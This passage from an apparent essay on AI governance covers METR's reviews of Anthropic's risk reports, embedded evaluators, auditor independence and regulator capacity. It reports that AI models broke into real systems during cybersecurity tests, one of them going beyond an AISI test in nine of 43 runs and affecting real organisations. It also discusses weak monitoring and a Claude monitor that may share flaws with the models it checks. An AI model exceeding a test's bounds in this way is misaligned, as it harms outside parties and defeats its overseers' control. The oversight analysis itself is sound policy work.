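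Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws too. Mowshowitz thought it overrode so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The states' penalties are small, but overriding their laws could take away a protected way for employees to report a danger.

### What METR found at Anthropic

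Anthropic has let outsiders see more than US law requires. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports. Its October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions.

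METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on how well the safeguards or training worked. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

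In bow-tie diagram terms, METR thought the risk was low more because the cause was weak than because the barriers were strong. That reason for confidence will disappear as the models improve, even if nobody at Anthropic makes a mistake.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

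METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks from using AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, though not necessarily because of it, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models.

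There is better evidence that outside scrutiny changed what Anthropic knew. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff discovered the missed records in August because they were gathering files for METR, an outside organization, which had not yet read them.

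### A reviewer the company can send home

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

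It has already used a similar right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, because they cannot check it against the evidence.

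Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges' most serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

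METR criticised Anthropic twice in 16 days that autumn, despite being close to the company. A harder test of its independence will come if it finds something that would stop a major Anthropic launch.

There are also too few human evaluators. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million records, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Six people each reading 100 of these a day, 250 days a year, would need about 61 years. Anthropic used Claude, its own AI model, to read them and found no other incidents as severe. That was probably the only practical choice, but the Claude model doing the checking might have shared a weakness with the Claude models it was checking.

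METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. All four companies took part voluntarily.

### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal system with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

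They also want to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait before moving to or from a company they might audit. A separate body could revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after auditors missed or ignored fraud at companies such as Enron.

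Anthropic's current arrangements fall short of this because the company picks its own evaluators. One of them is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its business clients. Accenture may do the work well, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

Auditors also need criteria to audit against, and technical standards offer limited help so far. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose systems. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under this standard. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures, but it does not show that a particular model's safeguards work.

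Better standards would still need somebody to enforce them. ISO 14971 matters to medical device makers largely because regulators expect them to manage risk before they sell anything.

### An INPO for AI

AGI companies could instead inspect one another, as nuclear utilities do through INPO. The idea has received little attention compared with other nuclear analogies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons and international agreements. The smaller group on domestic safety mostly favours a single government overseer, sometimes helped by private auditors. Hatz's discussion of that group does not mention INPO.

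Such a body would be affordable. An INPO inspection took about 20 people five or six weeks, or 100 to 120 person-weeks. Inspecting ten AGI companies twice a year would therefore take 2,000 to 2,400 person-weeks, or about 50 full-time inspectors. Even at $1 million each, they would cost $50 million a year, or $5 million per company, which OpenAI was spending every ten days on reviewing what its agents had done.

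Finding the inspectors would be harder. INPO borrowed many of them from other utilities, which could lend their experts at little competitive risk because they mostly served different regions. AGI companies compete for the same customers, and a visiting expert might learn how a rival trains its models. The body would therefore need to employ mostly permanent staff or limit visitors from rivals to subjects such as how a company handles alerts and exemptions.

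An industry body for AI would also need a way to punish a company that ignored it. INPO could rely on the nuclear insurer and, as a last resort, on a regulator that could close a plant. AI has no such insurer, and the US has no regulator with that power over AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets companies exchange safety information but does not inspect or grade them.

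Access to information could give companies some incentive to report risks. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that only developers who report their own risks and incidents should receive other developers' reports. A company that stopped reporting would then no longer learn about dangers its rivals had discovered. This might persuade a careful company to keep reporting, but it would have less effect on a careless one, which would not value the reports much.

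The body would also have to avoid discussing release dates, given the antitrust lawsuit over the companies' statements about slowing down. Inspections and shared warnings don't require the companies to agree on timing.

### Would a regulator know enough?

Kolt and colleagues list four things a government body needs to receive companies' safety information: the ability to keep secrets, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to act, and independence. A common objection to regulation is that officials will not understand the technology, and Kolt and colleagues admit that governments will need significant time and talent to develop all four.

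The people who drafted the EU's safety chapter had the same worry and asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed the rules would cover about five to 15 companies, or roughly ten officials for each. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power is covered, and there may soon be hundreds of those, so that with 300 models there would be one official for every three.

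They also complained that officials had so many urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to track where AI was heading. They cited the UK institute as a model because it offered unusually high pay and recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Hiring experts from AGI companies can create conflicts of interest, since they may have friends there and may hope to go back. Rules that make them wait before returning would help, but would also deter some of them from joining the regulator. A regulator without such experts is no safer, because it has to rely on what the company tells it, as the FAA did with Boeing's software. The EU can at least compare reports from several companies, so an official who knows little about one company's methods can ask why a rival does something different.

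Expert officials can make dangerous mistakes as well. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on a cybersecurity task, it deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did. The model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident and has changed its practice. Any regulator that tests dangerous models needs to analyse the hazards of its own tests.

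### Compliance or culture?

Kolt and colleagues argue that a duty to report could strengthen safety culture across the industry, because outsiders would check companies' claims and careless developers would have to invest more in safety. This is plausible, but they support it with comparisons to other industries rather than a test.

Official pressure had mixed results in hospitals and at AECL. It led to better hygiene in English intensive care units and a better analysis of the Therac-25, though neither case shows that it improved the safety culture. In Ontario hospitals, it produced little more than reports of near-perfect compliance.

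Compliance can be enough where an outsider can check the result. An inspector can find out whether monitoring software was running during a test, or compare the tests a company planned with those it finished, but can't check a worry that an engineer decided not to mention.

A legal requirement to measure safety culture could make the measurements less accurate. If the AI Office treated a staff survey as evidence of compliance, managers would have a reason to hint to staff which answers to give. An outside body should run the survey and keep individual teams' answers from their managers.

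Outsiders may be more useful as people whom staff can call, as Michigan's nurses could call the programme's leaders. Employees of AGI companies are starting to get similar contacts. The Commission opened a channel for AI whistleblowers in November 2025, and staff at Anthropic now share their offices with METR's evaluators.

The threat of a call to an outside body works only if that body can act. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and California's attorney general can sue. METR can publish what it learns, except for anything Anthropic requires it to remove.
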